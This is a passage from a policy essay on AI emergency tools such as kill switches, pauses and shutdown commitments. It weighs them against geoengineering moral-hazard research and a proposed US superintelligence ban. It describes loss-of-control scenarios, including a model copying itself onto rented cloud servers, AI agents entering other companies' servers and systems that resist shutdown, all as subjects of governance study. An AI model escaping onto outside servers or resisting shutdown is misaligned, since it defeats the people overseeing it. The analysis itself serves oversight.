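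Gardiner also asks whether an "evil" is more than a serious drawback. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he suggests that decent people may refuse even to consider some options, and that making a terrible choice can stain a person's life even if the choice was right. His example is the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must give up one of her children to the Nazis or lose both. Decent people can consider planning to switch off a computer service, so the first objection mostly disappears. The second can still apply. If an official cuts power to a data centre knowing that patients will die, and those patients were in no danger from the AI, the official has killed people who would otherwise have lived. Suspending a haulage firm's account involves no such choice, so step 5 holds only for broad shutdowns. It fails for conditional commitments because making a promise harms nobody,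 although keeping it might.

### Would the tools be missing without preparation?

Step 8 depends on what governments and companies could improvise in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues tested this for governments in a pilot study from August 2026. They list 65 capabilities, each defined as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use.

Their scenarios cover four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had been improving itself. They ended up with 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

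For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, the team answered three yes-or-no questions. Does the crisis create a need for this capability? Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? Would the response fail without it? The team then rated the capability's effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. Side effects are low if they are limited to money and effort, and severe if they last for years after the measure ends or fall on people who were in little danger from the crisis. Suspending one customer's account would have low side effects, while sulphate that caused droughts in another country would have severe ones.

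Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. The team would divide the crisis into stages and find the earliest one at which a government would need to cut the model off, would know this, and could reach the servers. They would base the effectiveness rating on that stage. They would then find the last stage before delay made the measure less effective or more harmful, and ask whether a government starting from nothing could have it working by then. A government could therefore pass this test even if it missed the earlier stage.

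The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that governments could not generally use 12 of them without preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where governments can use existing institutions.

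Loss of control was also the kind of crisis in which gaps in preparation mattered most. In at least one scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that had prepared half of them might do no better than one that had prepared none. Coordination between institutions helped in many scenarios, but mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4 per cent. Cutting off a system in use did so in 32 per cent, the highest share for any capability. The only capabilities needed solely in the worst scenarios were ways of containing models, computing power, systems in use or infrastructure, and shutdown infrastructure is largely meant to provide these.

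These numbers deserve little weight. The study rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, so it covered at most 364 of the 1,820 possible pairings with the 28 scenarios. Nobody rated any capability more than twice, and the raters were the researchers. They chose scenarios for variety and, when several fitted the same combination, preferred the more severe. The 62 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate the chance that a real crisis would catch a government unprepared. Under the rating rules, the researchers also had to assume that anything a capability depends on was missing, which makes improvisation look harder. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative, and the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement.

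Even a complete version of the study could not show that preparation has to begin soon, because the method identifies only what a government needs. When to start depends on how long the preparation takes and when the danger arrives. Chips that report their own location, for example, would take four to five years to become widespread. If the danger arrives in 2028, it is already two or three years too late to start. If it is fifteen years away, there are about ten years to spare. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but wasting some money by starting too early is better than not having the tool. This is a good argument for beginning now, as long as the preparation itself does little harm.

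Step 8 is less convincing for shutdown infrastructure. Companies can already cut the power to their own servers, and agreeing on emergency contacts or running a drill takes weeks or months. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that governments improvised their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. But those governments had days or weeks to respond, while AI agents can act within minutes. Preparing a shutdown takes so little work that even a modest gain in speed justifies it.

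For conditional commitments, step 8 is in one sense trivially true, because nobody can make an advance promise after the event. A company can still stop without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training run in November. But it can't wait until a crisis to give other companies confidence that it will stop.

### Preventing the emergency directly

Even if a tool would be unavailable unless people prepared it in advance, something else may be more worth preparing. Gardiner argues that if a good option would prevent the emergency, it may not matter which lesser evil people would choose during it. Declining to build the dangerous system is the obvious AI counterpart to his wall around the pond.

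Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, and he and Casar unveiled it on 23 September.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second is AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying either kind, and would pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level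 department had established safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before releasing it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help people design weapons of mass destruction. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

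These definitions may be too broad. Some models already on sale match people on a wide range of tasks, so a strict reading of the first definition might ban them. The ban on help with weapons could have the same problem as Anthropic's old weapons threshold. Much of the bill's effect would depend on where the department decided to draw the line.

The bill counts as prevention here because it would take effect before a crisis. But enforcing it would require much of the same equipment as the emergency tools. To know whether companies were observing the pause, the department would have to find large collections of chips and check how their owners used them. It would also supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any illegally built superintelligence. So Congress would not have to choose between this kind of prevention and pause capacity the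 way a government might have to choose between clean energy and sulphate.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, who also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. If China continued development, an American pause might only change which country built superintelligence first.

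The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but its chances have improved since the election. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban to top the Democratic agenda "on day one", though moderate Democrats may not agree. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and President Trump could veto it.

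Prevention's poor odds make it risky to rely on alone, though they don't make it the wrong policy. Gardiner's objection would be stronger if preparing emergency tools used up money or political support that could otherwise secure a ban. Building the capacity to pause AI seems unlikely to do this, because a ban needs the same inspectors. A compulsory off switch is more likely to compete with a ban for political support, because legislators who have voted for the switch may feel able to vote against a ban.

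Gardiner's other alternatives, such as a reserve of solar panels, also have equivalents in AI. Hospitals could keep enough staff who can schedule operations by hand, and software companies could fix flaws before AI agents find them. These measures would help even against a copied model that nobody could locate. They would also make a shutdown less harmful, so they deserve at least as much attention as the switch.

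### Can the same people be trusted with the tools?

If governments and companies are too reckless to prevent a crisis, it is unclear why anyone should expect them to use an emergency tool well. In *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering* (2023), the philosopher Britta Clark found this inconsistency on both sides of the climate debate. Clark asks that assumptions about political actors be accurate, and that they stay the same throughout an argument unless there is a good reason to change them.

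Clark considers an argument for research by Joshua Horton and David Keith, who say that countries will probably not cut emissions enough, that the world's poor will suffer most, and that sulphate could relieve some of that suffering. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin objected that rich countries that care too little about the poor to cut their emissions are unlikely to design sulphate injection to benefit the poor. Clark thinks Horton and Keith can answer this, because a rich country that cools itself may cool a poor one as a by-product. But a country that selfish would have even less reason to cut emissions once sulphate was keeping it cool, and this is usually missing from the argument for research.

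Critics of solar geoengineering research make the opposite mistake. In 2022, more than 60 scientists and other academics called for an international agreement not to use the technology. They thought the current world order could not govern it fairly but could eliminate carbon emissions. Clark points out that the same governments would have to do both. Critics can reply that sulphate would make governments behave worse, but they have to give evidence for that.

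Consistent pessimism weakens the case for shutdown infrastructure less than the case for the other two AI tools. A company that neglects prevention saves money while everybody else shares the risk. But once its own agent is inside another company's servers, it faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it has an interest in stopping the agent. In July, for example, OpenAI missed early warning signs but began stopping the tests on the day the alert went off. It is therefore consistent to expect a company that neglected prevention to respond quickly once an incident is under way. A quick response is less likely if the model earns billions and the victims are strangers, which is why a government might need the power to order a shutdown.

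A pause is harder to reconcile with pessimism. If competition kept companies from slowing down in time, a company that paused during an emergency would also fall behind its rivals. A pessimist should expect pauses to be short unless rivals can verify that the others have paused too, and the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. Advocates can reply that verification would change each company's incentives, since a company loses less by pausing if its competitors have to pause too. That reply is consistent with pessimism, but it depends on verification methods that do not work yet.

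The argument is weakest for promises that a company can rewrite. Anyone who thinks companies put commercial advantage before safety should expect them to drop a promise once keeping it hurts their business. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even before reaching that point.

The supporters of a ban also have to be consistent. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Supporters can consistently distrust companies and trust a regulator, but this regulator would be a cabinet department whose head the president would choose. In the week the sponsors unveiled the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence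 wins". A department run by his appointee might approve every plan it received. The ban's supporters are therefore relying on a future president to enforce it, or on Congress to write rules that leave the department little discretion.

The bill as drafted gives officials a great deal of discretion. Wilkins reports that the head of the department would define "advanced" AI and have complete access to companies' data centres. Anyone who opposes a government kill switch because officials would abuse it cannot comfortably support this bill instead. Supporters of a kill switch also cannot dismiss the ban just because Congress is unlikely to pass it, since Congress has not passed the kill switch either.

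Clark proposes assuming that powerful people and organisations will keep pursuing what they see as their own interests. What everyone else should do then depends on how the powerful misbehave. Clark imagines ten people who need a dam against a flood, five of whom won't help build it. If those five just sit drinking coffee, the others should work harder on the dam, but if they steal materials and break down finished sections at night, the others may do better to prepare for the flood separately. AI companies have done some of both. Several of their leaders have asked for government oversight, which suggests that prevention is still worth pursuing, but the companies have kept building the systems they warn about.

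People can't rely on this assumption when it concerns their own behaviour. An oil executive, for example, can't justify a decision by assuming that oil executives will behave badly, because the executive's own conduct helps make the assumption true. The head of an AI company can reasonably take competitors' behaviour as given, but not the company's own. The companies in a race can therefore all blame one another for their speed.

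Clark argues that even if geoengineering research slowed mitigation, that would not by itself show the research to be a mistake, because the world without it also has too little mitigation and has no means of relieving the consequences. For AI, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous loss of control and, without preparation, an 80 per cent chance that nobody could stop it. The risk of an unstopped disaster is then 8 per cent. If emergency tools halved the chance of failing to stop it, but made developers careless enough to raise the chance of a loss of control to 15 per cent, the risk would fall to 6 per cent. If the chance of a loss of control rose to 20 per cent, the risk would still be 8 per cent, and any misuse of the tools would leave the world worse off than without them.

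## Has research on solar geoengineering weakened efforts to cut emissions?

In the loss-of-control example, emergency tools stopped being worthwhile once they made developers careless enough to double the chance of an accident. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but climate researchers have spent about a decade looking for a similar one in solar geoengineering. They have found little sign that hearing about solar geoengineering makes ordinary people less willing to cut emissions. They know much less about how it affects governments and companies, which make most of the important decisions.

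### What "moral hazard" covers

People in the climate debate use "moral hazard" for at least four worries. Somebody who has heard that sulphate could cool the planet might decide not to install a heat pump. A voter might turn against a carbon tax. A government might set weaker targets because its planners expect sulphate to make up the difference. And an oil company that never wanted targets might cite sulphate when lobbying against them. Evidence about one of these worries is little help in judging the others, because ministers could, for example, weaken a carbon tax that voters still support.

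In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner and Merk argue that the worry about geoengineering weakening efforts to cut emissions is mostly about crowding out rather than moral hazard in the insurance sense. Crowding out happens when one protective measure displaces another. Economists usually keep the term "moral hazard" for dealings between two parties, where one bears the cost of the other's risks. For example, a household with fire insurance may put off repairing its wiring because the insurer would pay for much of the damage. If an uninsured household puts off the repair after buying a fire extinguisher, the extinguisher has crowded out the repair, but the household carries the whole risk itself.

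Geoengineering has been compared to statins. A patient who already exercises sensibly may do slightly less after starting the pills, which could be rational. But most people don't exercise nearly enough, just as most countries don't cut emissions nearly enough. For them, the prescription could either become another excuse or frighten them into doing more.

*Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021) explains that public policy can make geoengineering more like the insurance case. If a government develops the technology and its citizens respond by emitting more, the government provides the protection and the citizens take the risk.

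If solar geoengineering with sulphate were safe and reliable, cutting emissions a little less might be a sensible trade-off. Wagner and Merk object that the term "moral hazard" makes every such trade-off sound like a moral failing. They add that critics raised the same worry about health insurance, seat belts and Benjamin Franklin's fire brigade in Philadelphia, all of which reduced deaths and suffering. These examples are somewhat selective, because they are all backups that turned out to work.

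### Telling people about geoengineering

The first experiment to test this worry on individuals used real money. In 2015, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz gave each of their German participants €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets (*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, 2016). Each €1 offset paid for a cut of 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. All participants first read about climate change. One group of 211 also read about putting particles into the stratosphere, including the risks and benefits. Another 204 read extra material about future warming, to check whether any difference came simply from reading more. The remaining 243 read nothing further.

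People who read about the particles bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.22 in the group with extra climate material and 4.00 in the group with none, but these differences were not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' attitudes and backgrounds, Merk and colleagues estimated that the particle text added 0.77 offsets, which was significant. They suggest that people saw the technology as a threat and wanted to make it unnecessary. Participants who thought the method would work had the best reason to buy fewer offsets, but they did not. The analysis covers only 658 of the 1,262 people who finished, mainly because many went too fast to read the text properly.

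*Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote in an imaginary referendum on a carbon tax. The tax would start at $15 a ton and cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 68.7 per cent among people who had just read about solar geoengineering and 65.5 per cent among those who had not. The raw difference was not statistically significant, but an adjusted estimate of 3.5 percentage points was. The increase came from people with egalitarian or communitarian views, who mostly supported the tax already. Support rose from 79.8 to 86.1 per cent among egalitarians and stayed at about 46 per cent among people with more hierarchical views.

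Both adjusted estimates are doubtful. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two teams adjusted for answers that participants gave after reading about geoengineering. Merk and colleagues, for example, adjusted for how strongly people felt obliged to help with climate change. If the text had altered that feeling, the adjustment would undo some of the benefit of random assignment and could bias the result. The unadjusted figures avoid this problem and show no clear effect in either direction.

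Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, took more precautions, registering their analysis in advance and hiding the experiment's purpose by having 2,284 Americans read about several controversial topics. One text, which differed between groups, covered solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence of their earnings to a charity and click on links to real petitions. Of those who had read about geoengineering, 15.4 per cent gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.8 per cent of those who had read about racism. For clicks on a climate petition, the figures were 15.3 and 15.8 per cent. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds made almost no difference.

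Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that any effect is absent or negligible. That is a little strong, because their experiment makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. They estimate a rise in donations of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the 95 per cent confidence interval includes a fall of up to 2.7 points. Few people donated, so a fall of that size would be nearly a fifth of the donors.

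One of Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's unplanned comparisons is also less reassuring. On a five-point scale, people who had read about ordinary emission cuts rated their intention to reduce their own emissions at 3.45, and those who had read about geoengineering rated theirs at 3.25. The researchers don't count this as moral hazard, because people who had read nothing about the climate scored 3.29, about the same as the geoengineering group. But if newspapers and ministers discuss geoengineering instead of emission cuts, the relevant comparison is between 3.45 and 3.25.

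Antoan and colleagues tested this competition for attention directly. In April 2024, they showed 2,509 US residents a message about cutting emissions, a message about sulphate geoengineering, both or neither. None of the combinations had a significant effect on average support for eight climate policies. The sulphate message did change beliefs, by about a seventh to a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Readers became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, and more inclined to think that delay would force people to use harmful, unproven technologies.

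Support for cutting emissions seems to depend more on how solar geoengineering is described than on whether people hear of it. Antoan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Raimi and others in which support for emission cuts fell among Americans who read a highly optimistic account suggesting that they "wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change. A more moderate account had no such effect.

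### Games with a backup

Surveys measure how individuals respond, but countries also have to consider how other countries will react. Economists have therefore designed laboratory games in which players can work together to prevent a disaster or rely on a backup.

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, separated the players who could pay to prevent a disaster from the player who could use geoengineering. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024), a review of the economic research, describes the game. Four "citizens" paid into a common pot. If they reached a target, they kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they faced a disaster that would take everything. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could not pay in but could use geoengineering, which had between a 10 and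 a 90 per cent chance of averting the disaster. Citizens knew whether the policymaker had used it, but not how likely it was to work or whether it had worked.

In this game, citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering, so moral hazard did not appear. But policymakers expected citizens to stop, and therefore held back a tool that would have left everybody better off. The game's design made continued contributions more likely, because citizens who thought every probability of success equally likely still had good reason to contribute. They might behave differently if they knew the backup was reliable.

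In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), Cherry, Kroll and colleagues put 120 students into groups of three and gave each student 100 units of money per round. Players first invested in mitigation, and in some sessions the same players could then use solar geoengineering as a free backup. They preferred different amounts of cooling, and the highest amount anyone chose applied to the whole group. Players invested an average of 41.0 units in mitigation with the backup and 32.6 without it. They had reason to worry that others would choose too much cooling, since groups used about 25 per cent more than was best for them.

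The backup in that game always had the effect players chose. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) varied its reliability. Each group of four players had 200 tokens between them. Each token they contributed protected 1 per cent of what everybody had left, so 100 tokens gave full protection. If a group contributed less than that, any member could trigger the backup for free. Everyone kept their remaining tokens if it worked and lost them all if it failed. The table compares what 104 participants did with what economic theory predicts for self-interested players who are indifferent to risk.

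| Chance that the backup works | Predicted group contribution | Actual group contribution | Players who used the backup when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 40–50 tokens | 77.9 tokens | – |
| 10% | 40–50 | 95.0 | 7% |
| 30% | 40–50 | 92.3 | 3% |
| 50% | 0 in most cases | 93.2 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 65.4 | 80% |

Contributions rose when the backup was unreliable, probably because players feared that somebody would use it anyway. When the backup had a 50 per cent chance of working, only 15 per cent of players triggered it, but any one of the four in a group could do so. If each player decides independently, the chance that at least one triggers it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 per cent. Half of those attempts fail, so a group that falls short has roughly a 24 per cent chance of losing everything, which gives players a reason to contribute more.

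When the backup had a 90 per cent chance of success, contributions were 16 per cent lower than with no backup. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 12 groups played each round with the backup, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. This was also the only case in which most players were happy to rely on the backup, which is the situation that worries critics of geoengineering research.

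Results from theoretical models are also mixed. Heyen and Tavoni describe one by Moreno-Cruz in which similar countries cut emissions less when geoengineering is available, while a country that would suffer badly from another's geoengineering may cut more to discourage its use. Goeschl and others modelled the arm-the-future argument. In their model, the present generation decides how much to cut emissions and whether to develop the technology, and the next generation decides whether to use it. The next generation may judge the side effects differently and use the technology when the present one would not have wanted it to. The present generation can guard against this by refusing to develop the technology, or by cutting emissions further so that the next has less reason to use it. The model assumes that people today care enough about their successors' choices to make sacrifices to influence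 them, which is doubtful if they are already neglecting to cut emissions.

### Governments and companies

None of these experiments involved a government deciding on a real climate policy. Participants read a page or played a game for about an hour, with small sums at stake. A minister deciding whether to close a coal mine must weigh jobs, donors and the next election, any of which could make a distant backup attractive. Merk and colleagues say their results don't settle what policymakers or interest groups would do. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo acknowledge a similar limit but add that politicians partly follow public opinion. Heyen and Tavoni note that economic experiments usually give each decision to one person and leave out lobbying. They also knew of no experiment on geoengineering and mitigation in which the players could make agreements, as countries do.

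At least one politician has clearly used geoengineering as an excuse. According to Wagner's *Geoengineering: the Gamble*, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich wrote an article in 2008, while Congress was fighting over a climate bill, suggesting that the prospect of a cheap technical fix was a reason to ease off emission cuts. The bill failed, but that doesn't mean the article persuaded anyone. Wagner and Merk are sure that fossil fuel interests will use the argument again, but they still think the stakes are too high to stop the research.

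Bodansky and Parker (2021) made the best-known attempt to judge, by what governments have done, whether research weakens efforts to cut emissions. In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, they argue that a decade of experience doesn't bear out this fear, and that research can protect against false hopes. They wrote the paper after Harvard scientists, under pressure from Indigenous and environmental groups, postponed a small experiment that would have released a tiny quantity of reflective particles over Sweden.

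Bodansky and Parker's main example of a false hope is ocean iron fertilisation, which means adding iron to the sea so that algae grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it down when they die. The oceanographer John Martin, who helped to propose the idea in 1988, reportedly joked that with half a tanker of iron he could start a new ice age. More than a dozen field experiments then cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects. Policymakers and funders mostly turned to other ways of removing carbon. Bodansky and Parker argue that if critics had stopped the field research, governments might have kept believing in the method and tried it on a large scale in a crisis.

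Their other example is the United Kingdom. In 2009, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, recommended spending £100 million on geoengineering research. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and the government funded three projects on solar geoengineering. These ended in 2014 and had not been renewed when Bodansky and Parker wrote. British emissions fell by more than 30 per cent after the 2009 report, and in 2019 Britain became the first major economy with a legally binding net-zero target.

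Bodansky and Parker admit that nobody knows what Britain would have done without this research. SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, an online guide, notes that the effect on emissions would be hard to establish even in retrospect, because there is no second world without geoengineering for comparison. Britain is also a weak test, because its government paid for a few projects and let them lapse, so ministers never had a backup they could plan around. The iron example is more persuasive, but it shows what happens when research results are disappointing. If experiments suggested that sulphate was safe and effective, the protection that disappointing results provide would be gone, and Bodansky and Parker accept that this could happen.

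Duncan McLaren, a researcher at Lancaster University, replied in *Solar Climate Intervention* (2021), a set of letters in the same magazine. He accepts that hearing about geoengineering tends to increase concern about climate change among people in rich Western countries, but says that politicians and businesses have stronger incentives to look for excuses to delay. He also disputes one of the studies Bodansky and Parker rely on, in which British and American participants who read about geoengineering became slightly more concerned about climate change than those who read about regulating pollution. McLaren thinks this illustrates moral hazard, because people took the problem more seriously when the response didn't involve restricting their emissions. He is right that greater concern doesn't imply greater willingness to cut emissions, but the study measured only concern, so it can't show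 reduced willingness either.

McLaren also doubts that research will correct false hopes about sulphate, because small experiments can't establish how the whole climate would respond. More modelling could raise expectations, because most computer models leave out the technical and political problems that would make their carefully controlled injections impossible. He wants binding international rules and public consultation before research goes further, but not a ban. He criticises the Harvard team for not consulting the Saami people of northern Sweden first.

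In the same set of letters, the economist Joseph Aldy defends the research by questioning how moral hazard would work. He argues that a government that carefully balanced all its options would cut emissions less if it gained a new one, but that no government has balanced them that carefully. This is a fair objection to the simple economic argument, but it doesn't answer McLaren's worry about excuses, since a government that is already doing too little is the most likely to want one.

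### What carries over to AI?

The results suggest that a backup weakens prevention most when people think it is reliable and harmless. Sulphate injection is neither, and many people find the idea frightening. An off switch for AI sounds safer and more familiar, so people may respond to it more as they did to the 90 per cent backup in the 2023 game, or to the optimistic account in the 2019 experiment, than to the balanced descriptions of sulphate that left support for mitigation unchanged. A long pause in AI development is costly and unattractive, so having that option may weaken prevention less. If that is right, moral hazard could be worst for the emergency tools that do the least harm when used.

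The findings about personal behaviour are the least applicable to AI. Slightly less effort by each household matters for emissions because millions of households produce them, but households don't train frontier AI models and influence AI safety mostly as voters and customers. The most relevant evidence is therefore on support for carbon taxes and other climate policies, where balanced information about a backup made little difference. The experiments can't show how AI developers would respond, because developers have commercial incentives that no participant faced.

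Bodansky and Parker's argument that research guards against false hopes is probably stronger for AI than for sulphate geoengineering. A company can test a shutdown system on the equipment it will use in an emergency and hire people to try to defeat it, whereas a comparable test of sulphate would alter the world's climate. But a failed test corrects false hopes only among people who hear about it, and a company that has told customers and regulators it can stop its models has little reason to publish the failure.

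## Would AI emergency tools lead developers and governments to take more risk?

An emergency tool makes AI safer only if developers and governments don't cancel the gain by taking more risk. There is very little direct evidence on whether they would. The worry rests mainly on incentives, which are stronger for AI companies than for the drivers and cyclists researchers have usually studied.

A developer might cut safety testing from three months to one because it expects it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It might also supervise its agents less. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes this temptation for developers when software automatically undoes an agent's mistakes. If the software can cancel a wrongly booked flight, for example, the developer has less reason to make the agent check with the customer first, so the agent guesses more and fails more.

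Legislators could treat a shutdown law as sufficient and drop plans for mandatory testing. Investors and the public may ask fewer questions of a company that can turn off its models. Customers who feel safer may also rely more on the models, which would make officials slower to order a shutdown.

Rivals may each assume that somebody else will stop in time. Suppose a company that knew it alone had made a dangerous discovery would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time, leaving a 10 per cent chance of silence. If three companies make the same discovery and each relies on the others, each might raise the alarm only 40 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody does would then be 0.6³, or about 22 per cent.

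People sometimes, but not always, take more risk when a safety measure protects them, which safety researchers call risk compensation. A review by Hedlund in 2000, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found that it depends on how visible the measure is, how effective it seems, how much people gain by changing their behaviour, and how much control they have. The heads of an AI company know about the off switch, may well trust it, could earn billions by releasing sooner, and choose the release date. All four factors therefore point towards more risk, although most of the research concerns personal injury and health rather than business decisions.

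### Who gains and who bears the risk?

Most of the profit from an early release goes to the company, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. In a hypothetical case, releasing a model six months early earns a company $5 billion but adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $2 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $20 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, say $300 billion, so its own expected loss is only $3 billion, and it can still expect to profit from releasing early.

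A shutdown tool that halved the added risk would reduce the company's expected loss to $1.5 billion. The company could then expect to profit from releasing early even if the gain were only $2 billion, although the expected cost to the world would still be $10 billion.

Economists call the danger that a company's choices impose on others a hazard externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as one of the forces behind racing, together with impatience and the contest to arrive first. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms that share the risk of a common disaster race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. This suggests that an emergency tool both firms trusted could lower the risk enough to start a race that fear had prevented.

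Governments also gain from speed, because they want their own country to lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Officials who have decided how much danger they can accept may treat a new safety tool as permission to go faster. People in countries with no frontier developer would share the danger without any say in the decision.

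### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit?

Let p be the chance of a crisis without the tool, and q the chance with it, after people have changed their behaviour. Let s be the chance that the tool stops a crisis, and M the expected harm from misuse and false alarms, as a share of the harm a crisis would do. The tool helps if

q(1 − s) + M < p

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10 per cent and s is 50 per cent. If M is zero, the tool breaks even when q doubles to 20 per cent, as in the earlier loss-of-control example. If M is 2 per cent, the break-even q falls to 16 per cent. An M of 2 per cent could mean a one-in-five chance of a mistaken shutdown that does a tenth as much harm as a crisis.

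Now suppose developers believe that s is 75 per cent when it is really 50. They could let q rise to 40 per cent and still think the risk was 10 per cent, because they expect the tool to fail in only a quarter of crises. The true risk would be 20 per cent (with M at zero), twice what it was without the tool, even though the developers had not knowingly accepted any more danger.

The test also treats s as a single number, but Feldgoise and colleagues stress that different incidents need different interventions. Suppose a tool stops 80 per cent of crises on the developer's own servers but only 20 per cent of crises involving copies elsewhere. If the two kinds are equally common, s is 50 per cent. If the developer then feels safe enough to let more outside companies host the model, and three-quarters of crises come to involve copies elsewhere, s falls to 35 per cent. Changes in behaviour can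 therefore make a crisis more likely and the tool less effective.

### When would a developer use up the whole safety gain?

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that a rational company could more than cancel the gain from safety work. In the post's model, a company chooses how capable an AI system to deploy, given how much safety work others have done. A more capable system is worth more to the company if nothing goes wrong, but makes a catastrophe more likely.

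Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is safety work. The company values a world without the new system at 1, a world with it at 1 + C, and a catastrophe at zero. Its expected value is highest when it chooses C = S − 1, or doesn't deploy if S is 1 or less. The table gives the results in arbitrary units, first with no limit on useful capability and then with a limit of 3.

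| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With no limit, each improvement in safety makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company responds by deploying a more capable system. Flight was similar at first. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But airlines gain little by flying recklessly, so once people were flying regularly, further safety work made each flight safer. The table shows the same pattern with a limit of 3.

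AI companies are probably still far from the point where extra capability stops being useful, so the columns without a limit may describe them better. But the post leaves open whether the effect is large or small in AI. A company that misjudged the danger could also respond more or less strongly than the model predicts.

Competition usually makes this risk-taking worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which companies trade safety against performance. A cheap method of making AI safer lets each company take more risk to beat its rivals, which can cancel the entire safety benefit. In this model, a safety improvement can even increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

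The model also suggests that safety improvements help most when companies are careless. A company already going as fast as it can can't respond to an improvement by speeding up, so any improvement lowers the risk, but a company that has been holding back for safety's sake can go faster. The leading developers of 2026 seem to be somewhere in between. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training runs they could have started, so safety improvements could still make them less cautious.

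### The doomed rock climber

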